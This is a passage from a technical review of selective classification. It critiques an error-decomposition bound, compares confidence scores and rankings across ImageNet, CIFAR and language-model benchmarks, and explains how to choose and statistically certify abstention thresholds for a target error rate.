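The second term, the model-limits term, is faulty as printed because it can be zero however bad the classifier is. For two classes, let $p$ be the true probability of class 1 for a given input and $q$ the true probability that the classifier's answer is right. The paper defines the term as the average of $|q - p|$ over the accepted inputs. If the classifier always predicts class 1, then $q$ equals $p$ for every input, and the term is zero.

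Suppose $p$ is 0.2 for every input and the classifier always predicts class 1. It is right 20% of the time. At a coverage of 20%, perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy, so the gap is 0.8. The label-noise term is 0.2, because the best classifier would always predict the other class and be wrong 20% of the time. The ranking error is zero, since all inputs are equally likely to be right. The bound is therefore 0.2, far below the actual gap. The longer proof in the paper's appendix uses the same definition, so it has the same problem.

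The bound holds if the term is instead the best classifier's accuracy minus the actual classifier's accuracy on the accepted inputs. In the example, this is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which brings the total to 0.8. But label noise and model limits then already add up to the whole selective risk, which the gap can never exceed, so adding ranking error counts it twice. Averaging the first two terms over the inputs that the ideal score would accept fixes this as well. The three terms then add up to exactly the selective risk, which equals the gap at any coverage up to the classifier's accuracy.

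#### What the experiments found

The fault doesn't affect the paper's experiments, none of which uses ImageNet. They vary one source of error at a time and measure the resulting gap. On CIFAR-100 and on a set of car photographs, a large ResNet came closer to perfect ranking than a small convolutional network. On CIFAR images that several people had labelled, the curves were worse for the images they disagreed on most.

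Rabanser and Papernot also report figures for two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy and the E-AURC.

| Questions | Parameters | Accuracy | E-AURC | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
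| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model has a smaller gap because it makes fewer mistakes. Judging by the NAURCs, it doesn't seem to rank its answers any better relative to random ranking. Among the ImageNet networks, by contrast, the more accurate ones also tend to have lower NAURCs.

For the smaller model, E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Random ranking never has an E-AURC above 0.368, so the NAURC on the noisiest quarter must be at least 0.86, which is not much better than random. We would expect this if the answers to those questions were unpredictable. However, the split was based on agreement between people and language models, so the noisiest quarter may include questions that are clear but hard for language models.

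### Why recalibration can help after all

Rabanser and Papernot's claim that monotone recalibration barely reduces the gap is right about methods such as isotonic regression, which apply an increasing function to the MSP. Temperature scaling can change the order of the MSPs when there are more than two classes, so the claim doesn't cover it. The large gain that EfficientNet-V2-XL made from a better temperature is therefore consistent with the claim.

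Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge this and give a three-class example of such a swap. They expect the effect to be small because any two images can change places only at isolated temperatures, but that doesn't follow. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 produces every swap that lies between the two values, and 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion pairs, so the ranking can change completely even if each pair swaps at only one temperature.

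In their own experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap nearly unchanged. They trained their baseline networks in the ordinary way, without label smoothing, so the networks probably resembled VGG16, whose MSP already ranked its mistakes about as well as the logits allowed. They also used the standard form of temperature scaling, which tended to harm the ranking of overconfident networks in Galil and colleagues' survey.

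### Ensembles and scores from inside the network

For larger improvements, Rabanser and Papernot recommend scores that use more information than the logits of one network. In their comparison on CIFAR-100, an ensemble of five separately trained networks reduced the gap more than any other method.

But an ensemble also changes the predictions and usually makes fewer mistakes, which by itself tends to reduce E-AURC. Cattelan and Silva left ensembles out of their study partly for this reason, citing evidence that ensembles may simply be better classifiers, with no special ability to estimate uncertainty. Another reason was the computation needed to run several networks on every image.

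Another experiment by Rabanser and Papernot tests more directly whether a network contains unused information about its mistakes. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images. On the other 20%, they trained a small second network to predict from the ResNet's internal features whether the ResNet's answer was wrong. If this network predicts errors better than the ResNet's own confidence does, the features contain information about errors that the confidence score leaves out.

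On CIFAR-10 the predictor gained almost nothing over the course of training. On CIFAR-100 it gained a lot over the MSP, with or without temperature scaling, but little over the ensemble. On the car photographs, it improved on every method except the ensemble. The test measures squared error, so a predictor could also improve its score through better calibration, without ranking any better. Calibration is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because temperature scaling should have removed most of that advantage.

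Using this information is harder. A common approach is to measure how far an image's features lie from those of typical training images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compares one such score, the Mahalanobis distance, with the MSP for a vision transformer. The table gives AURCs, so lower is better.

| Test images | MSP | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| BREEDS (13 broad categories of ImageNet images) | 0.002 | 0.005 |
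| BREEDS, with subclasses missing from training | 0.105 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with Tiny-ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with photographs of house numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The distance helped in only two of the three tests that added images from unknown classes, and those tests excluded the network's mistakes on known classes. It was clearly worse than the MSP at finding ordinary mistakes.

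Combining the two kinds of score doesn't necessarily help either. Gogulapati trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and fitted a logistic regression to predict its errors. With the MSP and the entropy as inputs, the AUROC was 0.924, almost the same as for the MSP alone (0.923). Adding a simple feature distance lowered it to 0.881. However, the regression had only 76 errors to learn from, and it was fitted to predict probabilities, not to rank predictions. Shin and Kim's more careful combination improved on the MSP for ImageNet networks, but only slightly for ViT-B/16.

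Some of the gap can come from rounding, because computers round very high MSPs to exactly 1, which leaves them tied. *A Call to Reflect* reports that, with the usual 32-bit numbers, this happened to 53% of the vision transformer's predictions on BREEDS. With 64-bit numbers, the same network and formula gave an AURC of 0.0019 instead of 0.0046. At the network's accuracy of 97.9%, that is a drop in NAURC from 0.21 to 0.08.

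### New photographs and damaged ones

All the ImageNet results so far come from test images that resemble the training images. Cattelan and Silva also tested their repair on two variants of the benchmark. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs that other researchers collected using the original procedure. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, to the original validation images at five levels of severity. Cattelan and Silva tuned the confidence scores only on undamaged images from the original set.

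Networks that gained a lot from the repair on ImageNet gained a similar amount on ImageNetV2. For a ResNet-50, Cattelan and Silva measured how much coverage each score could keep while matching the network's original 80.8% accuracy among the answers. The last column below shows the coverage that perfect ranking would allow, which is the network's accuracy divided by that target.

| Test images | Accuracy | MSP | MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | MaxLogit-pNorm | Perfect ranking |
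|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet-C, level 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% | 72.9% |

On the damaged images, MaxLogit-pNorm closes about three tenths of the gap between the MSP and perfect ranking. On ImageNetV2 it closes about a quarter of the gap, while the tuned temperature closes none of it. These coverages assume the threshold was chosen using the new images' labels. A user who kept the old threshold would not know the resulting accuracy.

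### Does ranking get worse than the drop in accuracy predicts?

After the repair, every network had a higher NAURC on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. Cattelan and Silva call the degradation slight in *On selective classification under distribution shift* and significant in their longer paper, but in both they attribute it to the drop in accuracy. Less accurate networks have higher NAURCs even on ordinary images, and a network that loses accuracy because the images changed seems to follow the same trend.

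Their best evidence is a plot of NAURC against accuracy, where the strong correlation between the two persists when the plot includes ImageNetV2 and, for six networks from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-Large, ImageNet-C. They also report a correlation of 0.983 between the networks' NAURCs on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2. This means the networks that rank their mistakes best on one set also do so on the other, but the correlation would be just as high if the new images had damaged every network's ranking by the same amount.

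The plot would probably show a collapse in ranking on damaged images, but its scatter could hide a moderate extra loss. Settling the question would require comparing each network's NAURC on the changed images with that of an equally accurate network on ordinary ones.

Rabanser and Papernot are more pessimistic. They tested networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. The gap from perfect ranking grew as the images became less familiar, and they describe the classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong". But falling accuracy alone can also widen the gap, so their result is compatible with Cattelan and Silva's explanation.

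A confidence method that does well on familiar images can do badly elsewhere. In *A Call to Reflect*, averaging a vision transformer's outputs over runs with dropout gave a slightly better (lower) AURC than the MSP on tissue slides from familiar hospitals. On slides from a new hospital, its AURC was 0.304, compared with 0.063 for the MSP. AURC doesn't measure how much of this gap came from lower accuracy.

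### Images from unknown classes

A classifier in use may also receive images that belong to none of its classes. Any answer it gives is then wrong, so it should abstain. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposes counting these errors together with ordinary mistakes and mistakes on altered images. Researchers usually treat the detection of unfamiliar images as a separate task, but Liang and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector would leave the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. Depending on what counts as unfamiliar, the detector could also discard altered images that the classifier gets right. For the combined task, they recommend scores based on margins between raw logits, which they report are more reliable than scores based on the softmax. *Know When to Abstain* concentrates on altered images, because users of vision-language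 models can adjust the list of classes to suit the task.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested such mixtures on ImageNet with DeiT-B, a vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy. When the unknown classes were similar to ImageNet's, the MSP had the lowest AURC of 19 scores, at 0.241. When they were very different, its AURC was 0.098, and only one score did better, at 0.093. Most of the other scores were designed specifically to detect unknown images.

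Li and colleagues then used two scores at once, each with its own threshold. An image had to pass one test for belonging to a known class and another for a trustworthy answer. Combining the MSP with a feature distance lowered the two AURCs to 0.226 and 0.077. This comparison is biased toward the pair of scores, because at each coverage their measure uses the combination of thresholds with the lowest risk on the test images themselves, so adding a second score can never make the result worse.

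The training recipe also affected the ranking. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which may be one reason some vision transformers rank their mistakes poorly. CutMix raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.8%. But when the known images were mixed with similar unknown ones, it increased the AURC of the MSP from 0.202 to 0.258. It also worsened the ranking of the known images alone.

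A smaller experiment gives a more realistic idea of what a second score adds. Li and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 network using CIFAR-10 as the unknown images, then tested it with handwritten digits instead. They measured F1, which balances the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share of known images answered correctly. The better single score reached an F1 of 24.9 out of 100, and the pair reached 26.0. The pair would have reached 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the test images, so choosing them on the wrong kind of unknown image lowered F1 by about five times as much as the second score raised it.

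## Choosing a classifier and a threshold for a required error rate

Suppose that a user can tolerate mistakes in 2% of the answers and wants as many answers as possible. Cattelan and Silva report the coverage of three ImageNet networks at this target, with one of them measured both before and after they replaced its confidence score:

| Network | Accuracy | Coverage at 2% error | Left unanswered, of 10,000 images |
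|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | 61.9% | 3,810 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL, repaired score | 85.6% | 55.3% | 4,470 |
| ViT-B/32-SAM | 73.7% | 36.2% | 6,380 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL, MSP | 85.6% | 0% | 10,000 |

With the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the confidence score, ViT-B/32-SAM is the better choice for this user, even though EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate. But after the repair, EfficientNet-V2-XL classifies about one and a half times as many images as ViT-B/32-SAM.

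Which classifier is better also depends on the target error rate. A user who can tolerate 15% error doesn't need EfficientNet-V2-XL to abstain, since it is wrong on only 14.4% of images. ViT-B/32-SAM is wrong on 26.3%, so it would have to abstain on some. EfficientNet-V2-XL is therefore better for this user, even with the MSP.

### When the user knows the costs

Some users can say how bad an abstention is relative to a mistake instead of naming a target error rate. Chow's model assigns a penalty of 1 to a mistake, $d$ to an abstention and 0 to a correct answer. If $d = 0.1$, ten abstentions are as bad as one mistake. Answering has a lower expected penalty than abstaining when the chance of a mistake is below $d$, so the threshold $T$ in Chow's rule is $1-d$.

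We can apply this to the ten-image classifiers A (80% accurate, with mistakes at ranks 4 and 8) and B (70% accurate, with mistakes at ranks 7, 9 and 10). Answering the top $k$ images costs

$$\text{mistakes among the top } k + d\,(10-k)$$

The cheapest choice of $k$ depends on $d$:

| Cost of an abstention, $d$ | A answers | A's cost | B answers | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Top 3 | $7d$ | Top 6 | $4d$ |
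| 0.25 to 0.33 | Top 7 | $1+3d$ | Top 6 | $4d$ |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | All 10 | 2 | Top 6 | $4d$ |
| 0.5 to 1 | All 10 | 2 | Top 8 | $1+2d$ |

B has a lower loss than A when $d$ is below 0.5 and a higher loss when $d$ is above 0.5. At $d = 0.1$, the loss is 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B; at $d = 0.8$, it is 2 for A and 2.6 for B. AURC, NAURC, AUROC and AUGRC all rank B above A, so a user for whom abstaining is nearly as bad as being wrong would choose the worse classifier by relying on them.

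When $d$ rises above 0.25, A's best operating point jumps from three answers to seven, because accepting the images at ranks 4 to 7 adds one mistake but avoids four abstentions. Stopping partway would include the mistake at rank 4 but not all the correct answers that follow it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that meaningful penalties are hard to choose in many applications, such as deciding when a self-driving car should hand control to its driver. They let the user set a target error rate instead.

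### Why matching the target on a sample isn't enough

Picking the most lenient threshold whose observed error on labelled images is within the target doesn't guarantee that the error on new images will be too. If a threshold's true error is exactly at the target, the error on a new sample will exceed the target about half the time. Searching many thresholds makes this worse, because it tends to select one with few accepted errors by chance on the labelled images.

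*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured how often thresholds chosen this way lead to error rates above the target on new data. With 200 simulated labelled examples and a 5% target, this happened in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. With a real detector of AI-generated images, it happened in 34% to 52% of random splits.

### The binomial bound

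A guarantee has to allow for luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method uses an exact bound from the binomial distribution. Suppose that a threshold accepts $n$ labelled images and $k$ of those answers are wrong. The bound is the error rate $b$ at which seeing $k$ or fewer mistakes would have a probability of only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

If the user fixed the threshold in advance, the true selective risk is at most $b$ with confidence $1-\delta$. (Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.)

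With no mistakes, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. To certify an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence, the user needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.98} \approx 342$$

accepted images without a single mistake. One mistake raises the requirement to 458. Only accepted images count, so a classifier with 55.3% coverage would need about 620 labelled images to supply 342 accepted ones.

In practice, 342 accepted images are too few. A threshold with a true error rate of 1% meets the 2% target, but it has only a 3% chance of making no errors on 342 images. By the same formula, an 80% chance of certifying this threshold requires about 2,500 accepted images.

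Certifying an error rate takes many more accepted examples when the true error is close to the target. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the sample needed for an 80% chance of certifying an error rate of 10% with 95% confidence. If the true error is 5%, a single certificate takes 179 accepted examples, and certifying each of fifty groups of inputs simultaneously takes 450 per group. If the true error is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. It therefore helps to choose a threshold whose error is well below the target, although this reduces coverage.

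### Searching for the threshold

Users rarely know a good threshold in advance, so Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm finds one by binary search. It sorts the labelled images by confidence, tries the middle image's confidence as the threshold and computes the bound. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold next. Otherwise, it tries a higher one.

Each try adds another chance of being misled by luck, so the algorithm divides $\delta$ by the number of tries. For 25,000 images there are 15 tries, so each bound uses $\delta/15$. This raises the minimum number of accepted images, when none is misclassified, from 342 to 476.

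In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv ran the algorithm on half of ImageNet's validation images and tested the resulting thresholds on the other half. With thresholds chosen to meet the target error rate at 99.9% confidence, a ResNet-50 answered 26% of the test images for a 2% target, 49% for 5% and 65% for 10%. Its test error was below the target each time. The paper's abstract gives almost 60% coverage at 2% error, but that figure is for top-5 error. The guarantee reduced coverage somewhat because it required a calibration error rate below the target. At the 2% target, the 6,530 accepted calibration images included about 105 errors, while a 2% error rate would have allowed 131.

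The method is still in use, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?*, but it has two weaknesses. The published proof assumes that each threshold is fixed before anyone sees the labels, although the search uses earlier results to choose each new threshold. The search also works well only if risk generally rises with coverage. For EfficientNet-V2-XL with the MSP and a 2% target, the algorithm would return the last threshold it tried, with a bound above the target, so the user has to check the returned bound as well as the threshold.

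### Newer ways to correct for the search

Fixing a list of thresholds before looking at the calibration labels closes the gap in the proof. Gogulapati did this for five confidence scores on CIFAR-10, with 21 thresholds per score and three sample sizes, and divided the 5% total chance of failure equally among the bounds for the 315 combinations. With 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 5%, the classifier using the entropy score accepted 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong.

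With only 250 calibration images, neither of the two scores that used feature distance could certify the 5% target. Ranking matters so much here because, under this correction, the bound requires at least 171 accepted images, or 68% of the sample, even if all of them are classified correctly. A score that ranks misclassified images among those 171 therefore has little chance of certifying the target.

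*Learn then Test* (2021) describes how to avoid dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds. The user fixes an order for the thresholds, say from strictest to most lenient, tests each one with the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the earliest bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

This can certify much more coverage, but one mistake among the few highest-scoring examples can stop the testing with no coverage, even if more lenient thresholds would have passed. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which studies medical answers from groups of language models, notes this problem and therefore tests a whole grid of thresholds and accepts the correction for multiple tests. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a partial remedy, skipping thresholds that accept too few examples to pass even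 without a mistake. For 2% error at 99.9% confidence, testing would start at 342 accepted images. Skipping these thresholds seems essential on ImageNet, because wrong labels can make correct predictions near the top of the ranking look like mistakes.

If labelled images are plentiful, a simpler option is to choose the threshold on one set and certify it on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also considers this approach. Only one threshold is tested on the second set, so the test needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

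#### Tighter bounds and weaker promises

The choice of bound also affects how many examples are needed. Many methods use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simple but loose when errors are rare. In Zhou and Wang's setting, certifying a 5% target with Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,520 accepted examples without a mistake, while the exact binomial bound requires 149.

Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, compared nine families of bounds and favoured a newer type based on betting, which adapts to the observed losses. Zhou and Wang found that the exact binomial bound was slightly tighter than their version of the betting bound when each answer is either right or wrong, so there seems to be little reason to use anything but the binomial bound for ImageNet accuracy. The betting bound is more useful when mistakes differ in severity.

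Basu also found that testing thresholds in a fixed order raised certified coverage from 73.8% to 94.0% on requests to voice assistants, with a target of 10%. However, this target limits mistakes as a share of all inputs, which Traub and colleagues call generalised risk. At 50% coverage, it would allow 20% of the answers to be wrong. A user who needs reliable answers therefore needs to know whether a certificate limits mistakes as a share of all inputs or only of those answered.

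Other methods give a weaker guarantee in exchange for higher coverage. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) controls the error rate on average over calibration samples, so the threshold chosen from any one sample may give an error rate above the target. The paper tests this with a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, using 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy. The most lenient threshold that met the target on the calibration sample gave slightly under 90% accuracy on average, and lowering the allowed error by an estimated 0.6 percentage points brought the average slightly above 90%. *Learn then Test*, at 90% confidence, was much more conservative, and its results varied more between samples.

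The small correction is compatible with Zhou and Wang's high failure rates, because a threshold's error rate can be very close to the target on average and still exceed it in half of all samples. *LEC* (2025) also offers an average guarantee. Such a guarantee suits someone who will calibrate many systems and cares about their combined error rate. A hospital that will calibrate one system and use it for years has more reason to want a guarantee that holds with high probability.

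A certificate of low error does not show how often the system will answer. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) jointly certify a maximum selective risk, a minimum coverage and a minimum net benefit, which is the value of the answers minus the penalty for abstaining. Their method reports failure if no threshold meets the requirements. They tested it on three ImageNet ResNets.

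### When the images change

All these guarantees assume that future images come from the same source as the calibration images. Suppose 90% of the accepted calibration images are easy, with 1% error, and 10% are hard, with 8% error. The overall error is then 1.7%, which meets a 2% target. If half of the accepted images are hard once the system is in use, the error rises to 4.5%, although the network and threshold are the same.

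Zhou and Wang saw this happen with their detector of AI-generated images. They set thresholds on real images and fakes from four image generators, then tested on fakes from three others. With a 20% target and the exact binomial bound, whether a run exceeded the target depended almost entirely on which generators they had left out. No run exceeded it when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, but every run did when the test included all three.

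Certifying each group separately and using the strictest threshold made failures rare in the simulations, but at a 10% target it cut coverage from 62% to 2%. This method also offers no guarantee for groups missing from the calibration data.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) examines the less drastic remedy of giving calibration examples more weight if their kind is more common in the new setting. In the example above, the hard images would count more. This works if the mix of images has changed but the correct label for each image has not, and if the user knows the right weights. Large weights require more calibration data, and weights estimated from data need a further correction before the guarantee holds. Weighting can't help with a kind of image that the calibration set lacks.

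A user who repairs the confidence score still needs new calibration, because a better ranking doesn't determine where to put the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot recommend pairing selective prediction with a check for changes in the inputs.

### A procedure

A user who has several pretrained networks and a required error rate should first randomly divide labelled images that the networks were not trained on into a tuning set and a certification set. The certification set stays unused until the last step.

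1. **Repair the scores.** For each network, use the tuning set to compare the MSP with MaxLogit-pNorm and the logit margin, and keep the MSP if nothing clearly beats it.

2. **Compare whole curves.** Plot the risk-coverage curves of all the networks with their chosen scores. If one curve is lowest at every coverage, choose that network. Ignore small differences at very low coverage, where a handful of images determines the risk.

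3. **If the curves cross, pick the measure that fits the use.**

| What the user knows | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The highest acceptable error rate | Coverage at that error rate |
| How many images people can review | Selective risk at the matching coverage |
| The cost of a mistake and of an abstention | Total cost at each network's cheapest threshold |
| Only a plausible range of coverages | Average selective risk over that range |
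| None of these | AURC or AUGRC, along with accuracy |

4. **Certify one threshold on fresh images.** Choose a threshold whose error on the tuning set is well below the target, then compute the binomial bound once on the certification set. If the bound is too high, trying a slightly stricter threshold on the same images would invalidate the stated confidence. The user needs new images, or a list of thresholds that she fixed beforehand with $\delta$ divided among them.

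Fresh images matter even if the tuning set is large, because the chosen network and threshold probably did best on that set partly by luck. The user should also recheck the label of every accepted image in the certification set. Networks repeat some wrong labels, so rechecking only the images where the network disagrees with the label would make the error rate look too low.
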